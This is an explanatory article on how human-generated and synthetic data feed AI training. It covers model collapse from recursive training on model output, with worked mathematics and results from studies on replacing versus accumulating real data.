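# Human-generated data and independent human perspectives as a source of novelty for AI

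## What do people supply to AI systems, and what would it mean for AI to need it?

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their abilities from books, web pages, computer code, photographs and recorded speech that people made. People also keep supplying new material, for instance when a contractor rates two answers to the same question or an engineer writes out a worked solution. All of this is human-generated data, which means text, images, recordings, ratings or demonstrations that people make without a model producing the content. Synthetic data is training data that comes from a model or another program. Developers now use both, and it is an open question whether AI needs a continuing supply of human-generated data to produce anything new.

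### From text to a trained model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the probabilities are useful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the model then predicts the next token at each position in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token the author wrote more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.7 for a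 probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens. It filtered mass-produced, auto-generated pages out of the web text to lower the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when models train over successive generations on model output.

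Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since that extends the pattern. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, for which Lambert distinguishes three methods.

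In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and good responses, using the same loss function as in pretraining. Soon after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for a state-of-the-art result. Large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks.

Preference tuning deals with qualities that are hard to write down, such as tone. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Thousands of such comparisons train a reward model, which according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) is a separate network that predicts human preferences. The usual formula gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

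P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by two points, there is an 88% chance that a person would prefer it. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. From then on the reward model rates the responses, so people don't need to look at most of them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program that checks answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. This suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and automatic checks teach judgment. The checking program is a verifier,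 the general term for anything that accepts or rejects a model's output by a standard the model does not set. Verifiers include proof checkers, software tests, laboratory experiments and people.

People are doing a smaller share of the work in some cases. For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek uses one network to write responses and to grade them against rubrics, and trains the two skills together. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

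The training summaries that developers publish under the European Union's AI Act show that they still draw on people in many ways. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web pages crawled between about March 2013 and May 2026, conversations with ChatGPT users (subject to their privacy settings), synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, and examples of real office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists similar sources for Claude Opus 5, along with preference data, which can come from people or models, and texts acquired on paper. Neither company gives the share of each source, so the summaries don't show how much people contribute.

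### What it means to sample from a model

After training, the weights define a probability distribution over whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

To write text, the computer draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, each a sample from the distribution.

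A standard model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any text, including a proof that nobody has found. Whether a model *could* produce a new idea is therefore an almost trivial question. The difficulty is how long that would take. Suppose a proof takes three unusual moves and the model gives each a one-in-a-hundred chance. An attempt will contain all three about once in a million tries. A thousand attempts would almost certainly miss the proof, and even if one found it, something would still have to pick it out from the other 999. Rare cases like this proof make up the tail of a distribution, and a finite sample may miss the tail altogether.

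An outside source can help by changing the distribution of outputs so that a rare and useful move becomes common, or by selecting among the outputs, and people do both.

### Four things people supply

Suppose a mathematician's colleague shakes small beads into a jar and finds that, however long he shakes, they never fill more than a certain fraction of the space. She asks whether there is a limit that no amount of shaking can exceed, and whether it can be proved. Others in her field would use geometry, but she borrows a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which deals with keeping messages distinguishable on a noisy line. A month later she notices that one step is wrong unless every bead touches at least four others, and she fixes it. She then judges the result worth publishing because the method should work on other problems.

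The work began with the colleague's observation, a fact about the world that nobody could have deduced from the existing literature. Someone had to shake the jar to learn it. People supply vast numbers of such facts when they write down prices, symptoms, court rulings and the weather. They also supply facts about themselves, such as what they want and which words they have started to use this year.

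Her detour through coding theory added to the variety of ideas. She draws from a different distribution than her colleagues do, so an approach that is very unlikely for them is fairly likely for her. Most unusual approaches fail, so variety helps only when there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad without too much effort.

Correcting errors adds no new approach, but it can determine whether the work has any value. A checker who shares the author's blind spots will miss the same faulty steps, so the value of a second opinion depends on error correlation, the extent to which two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions or in the same direction.

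Her decisions to take up this problem and later to publish drew on standards of what is worth pursuing. Correctness is not enough, because a computer can print true statements about beads for ever and hardly any of them would be worth reading. Standards enter AI training through the ratings, the choice of training problems, and sometimes written principles. Lambert describes constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses, in which people write a set of principles and a model applies them to criticise and compare responses. One human document can shape a very large number of machine judgements this way, so the volume of human data is a poor measure of its importance.

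AI systems already do much of this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The example therefore distinguishes kinds of contribution but doesn't identify any that only people can make.

### External data and human data

Data can come from outside a model without coming from a person. A camera and a scale could measure how densely the beads pack. A proof checker could reject the faulty step, if a person or program had first translated the proof into a formal language. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. These are isolated computing environments that execute a model's commands, and the results depend on how the software behaves, regardless of what the model predicted. People built these tools and usually chose what to use them on, but nobody has to supply the individual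 results.

Conversely, if someone pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a web page under her own name, the paragraph does not count as human-generated, because its content came from a model.

The archive is all the human-generated data that exists at a given date. Fresh data is data from outside the model that was not in the archive, and it can come from people, instruments or experiments.

A proof that a model cannot keep improving without outside input would be important, but it would not show that the model needs people. That would also require ruling out instruments and other substitutes, and how plausible this is depends on what people contribute. Instruments can clearly replace people as a source of many physical facts, and programs can replace them for some kinds of correction. Other models or randomised search might supply variety, though it is less clear that the results would be as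 useful. Standards seem the hardest to replace, since a scale can measure the weight of whatever someone puts on it, but its readings don't determine what is most worth measuring next. This is only a first impression from the definitions, and a system might acquire workable standards from the archive or develop its own.

### Helpful, cheapest, indispensable

"AI needs people" can express three claims, and they call for different evidence.

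The weakest claim is that human input helps today's models. Developers can test this by comparing a model trained with the human data to one trained without it. A stronger claim is that people are the cheapest source of some benefit that other sources could also provide. Whether this is true depends on prices, which change. The strongest claim is that no system could do without human input, however much computing power and however many instruments it had. Experiments on current models cannot establish this, because the claim also covers systems nobody has built. Proving it would take an argument about all possible systems, and a single working counterexample would refute it.

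Human preference ratings show how easily three claims about human data can be confused: that it helps, that it is the cheapest source, and that it is indispensable. Lambert estimates that a single human rating costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a rating from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Developers still pay for human ratings, and his rule of thumb may explain why: human ratings are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI ratings are consistent but biased. Collecting more ratings averages out noise but does not reduce bias, so human ratings may be the better buy for some purposes. Lambert also claims that human data is indispensable, writing that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data". Developers' current use of human ratings is weak evidence for this, because AI ratings' price advantage has been growing and the bias of today's AI raters may not persist.

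A claim that AI needs something from people also has to specify a purpose and a time. A system whose job is to please its users needs information about what they like, more or less by definition, but that does not mean a system looking for new theorems needs the same people, or any people. Every leading language model needed the archive to be built, much as the mathematician needed her teachers. Someone could accept this and still deny that a model already trained on the archive needs living people to add to it.

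### Why the answer matters

This question matters in the long term because AI may become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularize the term, and such a system is still hypothetical. If a superintelligence could get something from living people that it could not get elsewhere, it would have a practical reason to keep them around and thinking for themselves, whatever its other goals, and people would have something to trade. If it would gain nothing from them, good relations between people and AI would have to depend on something else, such as the goals that developers build into their systems. If people were merely the cheapest source of something it could get elsewhere, they would have some bargaining power until a cheaper source appeared.

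Developers also face more immediate decisions about how much to spend on writers, raters and specialists, and how carefully to preserve text from before chatbots became common. Both depend on which of the four contributions is scarce and whether anything other than a person can supply it.

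## What happens when a model is trained on its own output?

The main reason to preserve text from before chatbots is the risk of model collapse. People now publish large amounts of machine-written text on the web, where developers collect training data, so each new model may learn partly from what earlier models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set, causing later models to misrepresent reality. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original distribution and often has much less variance.

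In the simplest version, developers train a model on human-generated data, then use the model to generate a new dataset. They train the next model on that dataset alone, and repeat. This is called the replace scheme because each generation's synthetic data replaces all earlier data.

### Where the errors come from

A finite dataset never matches its source exactly, and rare cases may be missing from it. This sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

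A model's limited capacity causes errors that more data cannot fix. Suppose a café's customers arrive mostly around 8 a.m. and 1 p.m., but the model can only represent a single bell curve. The best fit puts the peak at about 10:30 a.m., when the café is nearly empty. The next model trains on arrival times drawn from that curve, which contain no trace of the two original peaks. If this were the only kind of error, all the damage would occur in the first generation, because the second model can represent a single bell curve perfectly.

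Imperfect training adds a third kind of error. Even a model with enough capacity may end up far from the best fit, for instance because the objective is slightly wrong or the training algorithm is biased towards certain solutions.

The next model's training data contains all these errors with nothing to mark them as errors, so the model reproduces them and adds its own. Errors from different sources sometimes cancel out, but according to Shumailov and colleagues they more often accumulate.

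### How a rare item disappears

Suppose one record in 1,000 in a birdwatching archive is of a hoopoe. A simple model learns how often each species appears and generates 1,000 new records. The chance that none of them is a hoopoe is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If the training data contains no hoopoes, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives them a probability of zero. It will never generate one, and neither will any of its successors.

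In the other 63% of cases at least one hoopoe survives, but hoopoes can still disappear in any later generation. They have about a 47% chance of surviving two generations and a 16% chance of surviving ten. Their expected frequency stays at one in 1,000, so in the few runs where they survive ten generations, they are on average about six times as common as at the start. Resampling therefore removes most rare items and makes a few of them more common by luck.

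Biologists call this process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that this kind of resampling is identical to the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a finite population. Diversity, meaning the probability that two random records are of different species, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the number of records. With 1,000 records, it takes about 690 generations to halve. Rare species vanish within a few generations, while overall diversity has hardly changed, so early collapse is easy to miss. Eventually only one species remains, and each species' chance of being that one equals its share of the original archive.

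Common items last much longer than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word that occurs λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations.

This calculation doesn't depend on who recorded the birds. Hoopoes would disappear from an automatic camera's records in the same way, and new camera records could bring them back.

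### How a spread shrinks

The second example concerns a continuous quantity. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose each generation draws n samples from the previous Gaussian and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations the expected variance is

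E[σ²_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²_0.

For n = 100 and t = 100, an average of about 37% of the original variance remains. A few runs with unusually high variance raise the average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance still goes to zero with probability one. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a product can shrink even if its factors average one. For example, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original.

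Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a billion samples, sampling error alone would take something like a billion generations to eliminate the spread. In the simulations in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), pooling the output of several recent models also delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

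Larger datasets in each generation can help, but *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance survives only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. Each generation loses roughly 1/n of its variance, where n is the sample size, so if n grows as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the losses 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up without limit. The paper also shows that different definitions of collapse can lead to different conclusions. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size, the *expected* distance from the original distribution grows without limit. But *Context Collapse* shows that in almost every individual run the distance settles at a finite value, so by that measure there is no collapse even when the variance vanishes.

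### What real networks add

If sampling error causes collapse so slowly with large datasets, rapid collapse must come mainly from something else. *ForTIFAI* (2025) repeats the Gaussian exercise and finds that collapse is slow with the standard estimates but rapid when random noise is added to them.

Neural networks also have systematic biases, which can slow collapse or speed it up. Gilestro put several small networks through the same loop and compared them with pure drift. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than they would under drift alone. In language models, too, a rare item never becomes strictly impossible. But this protection is limited, because the network also gives probability to things that were never in the original data. A network that generates images instead concentrated on its most common outputs,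 and went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

Repeated training on model output need not degrade a model. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses simplified networks that learn from the output of earlier learners. Its theory predicts that successive generations can settle on a structured dataset, much as a language might become more regular as children learn it from their parents. The theory doesn't yet cover nonlinear networks, which include all language models. Still, it suggests that repeated training can amplify whatever a learner picks up easily, which is sometimes useful structure.

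### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a Meta language model that is tiny by current standards, with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process. The paper includes sample outputs up to the ninth generation.

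They measured the damage by perplexity on real Wikipedia text; lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token, the same penalty used in pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

In one condition, the later generations trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without any original text, and perplexity rose from 20 to 28. In the other, each generation trained for ten epochs on data that included a random tenth of the original data, and the degradation was minor. The conditions differ in training time as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text. The starting point is also unclear, because the paper elsewhere reports that fine-tuning on real text lowered mean perplexity from 115 to 34.

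An increase from 20 to 28 is a meaningful decline in performance, but the model had still learned much of the task. The printed samples look far worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

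Later models produced more of the text that was very probable under the original model, as the theory of lost tails predicts. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have produced, but these oddities are accumulated errors and don't restore the lost variety. To check whether repetitive text was responsible, the researchers penalised repetition during generation, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

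The researchers generated text by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returning the most probable result. This method favours typical text by design, which made the loss of tails more likely than sampling error alone would have. On the other hand, every artificial passage began from a real prompt, which probably kept the models closer to the original distribution than a fully closed loop would have.

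### Why lost tails stop models improving

Missing tails can also harm a model that doesn't get worse from one generation to the next. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's error and its amount of data, computing power or parameters. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how these laws change when a model generates the data. They use "collapse" to mean that additional data stops reducing the error.

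Their simplest theory treats knowledge as a list of separate items. The frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−β), which describes word frequencies and many other things well. The learner answers correctly if it has seen the item and fails otherwise. After training on T real examples, its error is proportional to T^(−(1−1/β)). For β = 3/2 that is T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves the error.

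Now suppose that a model generates the examples and never produces anything beyond the k most common items. Leaving out constant factors, the error becomes

E ≈ T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term is the share of real questions about items beyond the cut, and no amount of generated data reduces it. Suppose the generating model learned from a million real examples. For β = 3/2, its output covers roughly the 10,000 most common items, and the two terms are equal at about a million generated examples. A billion generated examples would hardly be better than a few million. If each generation trains on the previous one's output, each adds a similar term, so this part of the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

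The researchers found the same pattern in two experiments. They trained a small network to compute greatest common divisors, a task in which it learns new divisors in sudden bursts. A network trained on another network's answers did not learn some of these divisors. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on passages whose last 32 tokens came from the previous generation's model. The first generated dataset was still useful, although limited, and the second was much less useful. Mixing in 2% real data significantly reduced the problem.

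As in the founding experiment, the text-generation settings removed part of the tail. At each step, the researchers excluded the least probable tokens, which together held up to a tenth of the total probability, and gave extra weight to the most likely of the remaining tokens. Developers often use such settings because they make individual answers more reliable. A developer generating training data could choose different settings.

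### Models that train on one another's output

The web contains text from many models, so a new model is unlikely to train only on its predecessor's output. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) simulated training on such mixed output with two or three models at a time. In the two-model experiments, one model began with a private set of science questions and the other with school mathematics problems, and they shared a public collection of books. After each generation, both models added their output to a common pool that both could learn from.

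The table gives the average penalty per token (lower is better) for two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, before and after 15 generations.

| Model and test | Only human data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
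| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

The mathematics model got considerably worse at mathematics when trained only on generated data, with its perplexity rising from about 3.3 to 6.7. But when half the data was generated, each model almost kept its skill in its own subject and got better at the other's. Training repeatedly on the same human data led to worse results on the other model's subject than either mixture did.

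So a model can learn something new from data that another model generated. But the new information came from the human-written questions the other model had seen, and together the two models learned nothing that was absent from their combined human data. Gilestro points out that a model that has lost a rare item can recover it from another model that still has it, but not once every model has lost it.

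The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the models' outputs by cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two texts have the same numerical representation. When half the training data was generated, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on the science questions and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the public books. Similarity on the books also rose to 0.59 when the models trained only on human data, since they had the books in common. Exchanging data therefore spreads knowledge between models but also reduces the differences that made the exchange useful.

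### Recursive training of code models

Tests of generated code measure ability more directly than perplexity does, because a program either passes or fails. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, a model generated solutions to a fixed pool of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 of those solutions. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with automatic tests. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed when the training programs were unfiltered.

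| Model (parameters) | HumanEval+ before → after | MBPP+ before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1 → 7.3 | 29.4 → 1.9 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 → 10.4 | 49.2 → 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 → 4.3 | 58.2 → 8.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 → 13.4 | 38.8 → 21.4 |

These losses are much larger than those in the experiments with ordinary text. Qwen2.5-Coder had the best initial scores but ended with the worst result on HumanEval+, so strong initial performance doesn't necessarily make a model robust. Filtering the programs changed how much the models declined, but no filter kept a model at its initial level.

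The cause of the decline is harder to establish than the decline itself. Unfiltered training rewards a model for imitating its own programs whether or not they work, which surely explains some of the decline. But intensive fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage a model's other abilities even when people wrote the data, as the human-only column of Vu and colleagues' results shows. A comparison with the same number of rounds on fresh human code would show the effect of generated code more clearly.

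### Predicting the loss of rare cases

Running many generations takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to know the risk in advance. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) presents a method for forecasting it. The researchers generated data in six rounds, using only 128 examples per round, some fresh real data and the rest output from the previous model. They added random noise to some of the generated examples. They counted a run as a failure if the final model produced the most typical members of a rare group less than half as often as they occur in reality.

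The method handles chance and learning separately. Given how often a model produces rare examples, probability theory gives the exact chance that the next training set contains 3, 4 or 5 of them. The theory does not show how a model responds to each of these counts, so the researchers estimated this by training many separate models for one generation, with training sets based on a few short pilot runs. They combined the two parts to calculate the risk after six rounds, and fixed their forecasts before running the full sequences.

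In one setting, where the rare group made up 5% of the real data and 40 of the 128 examples were real, the forecast risk of failure was 25.6% and the observed rate was 26.4%. For nine of ten simple two-dimensional generators, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The tenth, an image-generation method called DDIM, had an average error of 16.4 points. Its behaviour kept changing over the rounds, while a method based on single generations assumes that behaviour stays the same.

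An experiment with small pictures of clothing shows that counting the images in each category can miss a loss within a category. After six rounds, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, even though a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. Noise had pushed other items over the boundary into the bag category and moved real-looking bags away from its centre.

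### What the experiments assume

Most of these results depend on nobody filtering the model's outputs. In the theory and in the main language experiments, everything the model generates goes into the next training set, including repetitive text and wrong answers. Developers usually filter their training data. DeepSeek, for example, removes mass-produced machine text from its web data. Filtering changes which examples the next model learns from, so the drift calculations no longer apply directly.

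The most severe results also assume little or no real data after the first generation. Zhang and colleagues are an exception, but they use only 128 examples per round. A group that makes up 5% of the data then has only about six members in a typical training set, so chance matters far more than it would in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Even in an enormous corpus, though, rare facts may appear only a few times, and the drift calculation suggests they could be lost long before common knowledge is in danger.

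Finally, the replace scheme requires developers to discard their earlier data. Vu and colleagues examined what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi model families, and found that the developers reuse older data and add new material.

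## Does keeping the original human data prevent collapse?

Keeping the original data prevents the worst forms of collapse in most settings researchers have studied. In the birdwatching archive, for example, if the 1,000 original records stay in the training data, the hoopoe record stays too, so hoopoes aren't permanently lost when a generation happens to produce none. It is less clear how close later models stay to the original distribution. That depends on how much generated data they train on and whether new real data keeps arriving.

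### Fixed and fresh real data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) compared three training loops for image generators. In the fully synthetic loop, later models train only on images from earlier models, much as in the replace scheme. In the synthetic augmentation loop, every model also trains on the same set of real images. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated images plus real ones that no earlier model has seen.

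The researchers ran these loops with StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and with a diffusion model on handwritten digits. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. They also measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look real, and recall, the share of the real variety that the generator covers.

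In the fully synthetic loop, FID rose and recall fell within five generations, and a faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each generation. When the generator was set to favour typical, high-quality results, as is common, the images stayed realistic but lost variety even faster. Adding the fixed set of real faces slowed the decline, but the researchers concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation".

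With fresh data, the models' error settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and generated images and on the sampling settings, but not on the first model. The first model's flaws faded over successive generations, but so did what it had learned from its own real data, because later models never saw that data again. Modest amounts of generated data improved the results, while larger amounts made them worse. The modest amounts helped because the previous model's output carries some information from real images that the next model doesn't see directly.

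### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, were more optimistic about keeping old data. They studied the accumulate scheme, in which each generation's synthetic data is added to all the earlier data. They analyzed linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates new answers for the same inputs, with new noise, and the next model learns from those.

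Under replacement, each model inherits the previous model's weights and adds a new error of the same typical size. If w_n stands for the nth model's weights and e_n for the error from the new noise, then

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n.

The errors are independent, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to n.

Under accumulation, the nth model trains on n equally large batches. The first n − 1 batches alone would give the previous weights again, and the new batch alone would give those weights plus e_n. Because every batch uses the same inputs, the combined fit is the average over the batches:

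w_n = [(n − 1) w_(n−1) + (w_(n−1) + e_n)] / n = w_(n−1) + e_n / n.

The new error enters at one nth of its size, so it adds only 1/n² as much to the expected squared error. After n generations the total is

E_n = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never reaches 2, because each term 1/i² after the first is smaller than 1/(i−1) − 1/i, and those differences, (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + …, add up to less than 1. The sum's limit is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error never exceeds the first model's by more than about 64%. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and about 1.63 times under accumulation.

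A larger training set alone does not produce this bound. If generation n discards the old data but generates n times as much new data as the first generation, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

The researchers also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. The table gives the average penalty per token on held-out stories (lower is better).

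| Model (parameters) | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Under accumulation, the models even improved slightly. Later models made one pass through a larger dataset and so trained for more steps, which probably explains much of the gain. But when the GPT-2 model's data was replaced, its penalty still rose to 2.18, although the dataset grew at the same rate.

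GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment was also synthetic. Keeping the original dataset protected the models from collapse, even though humans hadn't written it.

The results for images were more mixed. A face-generating model's error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Glasses and other accessories also seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent this rare feature even though it seldom generated it.

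### When the training set can't keep growing

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested accumulation in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had found collapse, including repeated fitting of a Gaussian. With 100 samples per generation, their formula puts the long-run average variance at about 98% of the original, whereas under replacement the variance eventually vanishes. The squared error of the mean ends up about 1.64 times as large as in the first generation, almost the same factor as in linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, accounted for this similarity by extending the bound to a broad class of statistical models.

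Training on all the accumulated data requires more computing power every generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which all the data stays in a growing pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds an equal batch, the original human data makes up only a tenth of the tenth model's training data and a hundredth of the hundredth model's.

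In five settings, including language models trained on TinyStories, the error rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. A pool helps even when the samples are small because one model's sample may miss an original record, such as the hoopoe's, but a later model's sample can still include it.

The researchers also tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the data, and found that both matter. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on many mixtures of real and generated responses to instructions. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones improved the results. With more real examples, generated data almost always made the model worse. Removing all the generated data sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did. The researchers removed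 overlong responses but didn't select for quality, so these tests don't show how well carefully chosen generated data would work.

### Same curve, different conclusions

When StyleGAN2 trained on a fixed set of real faces and a growing pool of generated ones, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad et al. counted this as a failure of fixed real data, but Gerstgrasser et al. thought the same graph showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

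Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, trace the dispute to different definitions of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues in effect counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to grow without limit. Error that doubles and then levels off is therefore collapse only under the first definition.

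Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Besides these two, researchers have used the word for a catastrophic increase in error, vanishing variance, a change in scaling laws, the loss or blending of whole categories, the loss of tails, and the appearance of invented data. These effects can be distinct even when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, with each new set replacing the last. Its expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks.

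Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the most dramatic scenarios, but that the threat to the tails of the distribution is real. Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this assessment is not independent. Still, the distinction explains the dispute well. It also affects how much accumulation should reassure developers, because a bound on average error does little to rule out errors on rare cases, as the missing glasses show.

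### A single outside observation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that very little outside data can prevent one kind of collapse. They study exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the Gaussian, the coin flip and the Poisson distribution for counts. Each gives an outcome s the probability (or density)

f(s) = e^(θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_Dφ_D(s)) / Z,

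where the φs are fixed features of the outcome, the θs are adjustable parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a coin, one feature is enough: 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters so that the model's average for each feature matches the average in the data.

Suppose a model of a coin gives heads a probability of 60%. It generates 50 flips, the next model adopts the share of heads in those flips as its own probability, and the process repeats. The share drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100%. These are absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. Because the expected share stays at 60%, the process ends at all heads with probability 60% and at all tails with probability 40%.

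Adding one flip of the real coin in every generation removes the trap, because a real tail can always bring tails back. This works no matter how many generated flips accompany the real one. A prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting method about which parameter values are plausible, can also help. For example, a prior might assume that coins rarely land heads every time. But the wrong prior may not help. In the researchers' Poisson example, a prior that favours small values still lets the average count fall to zero and stay there, while outside data prevents this.

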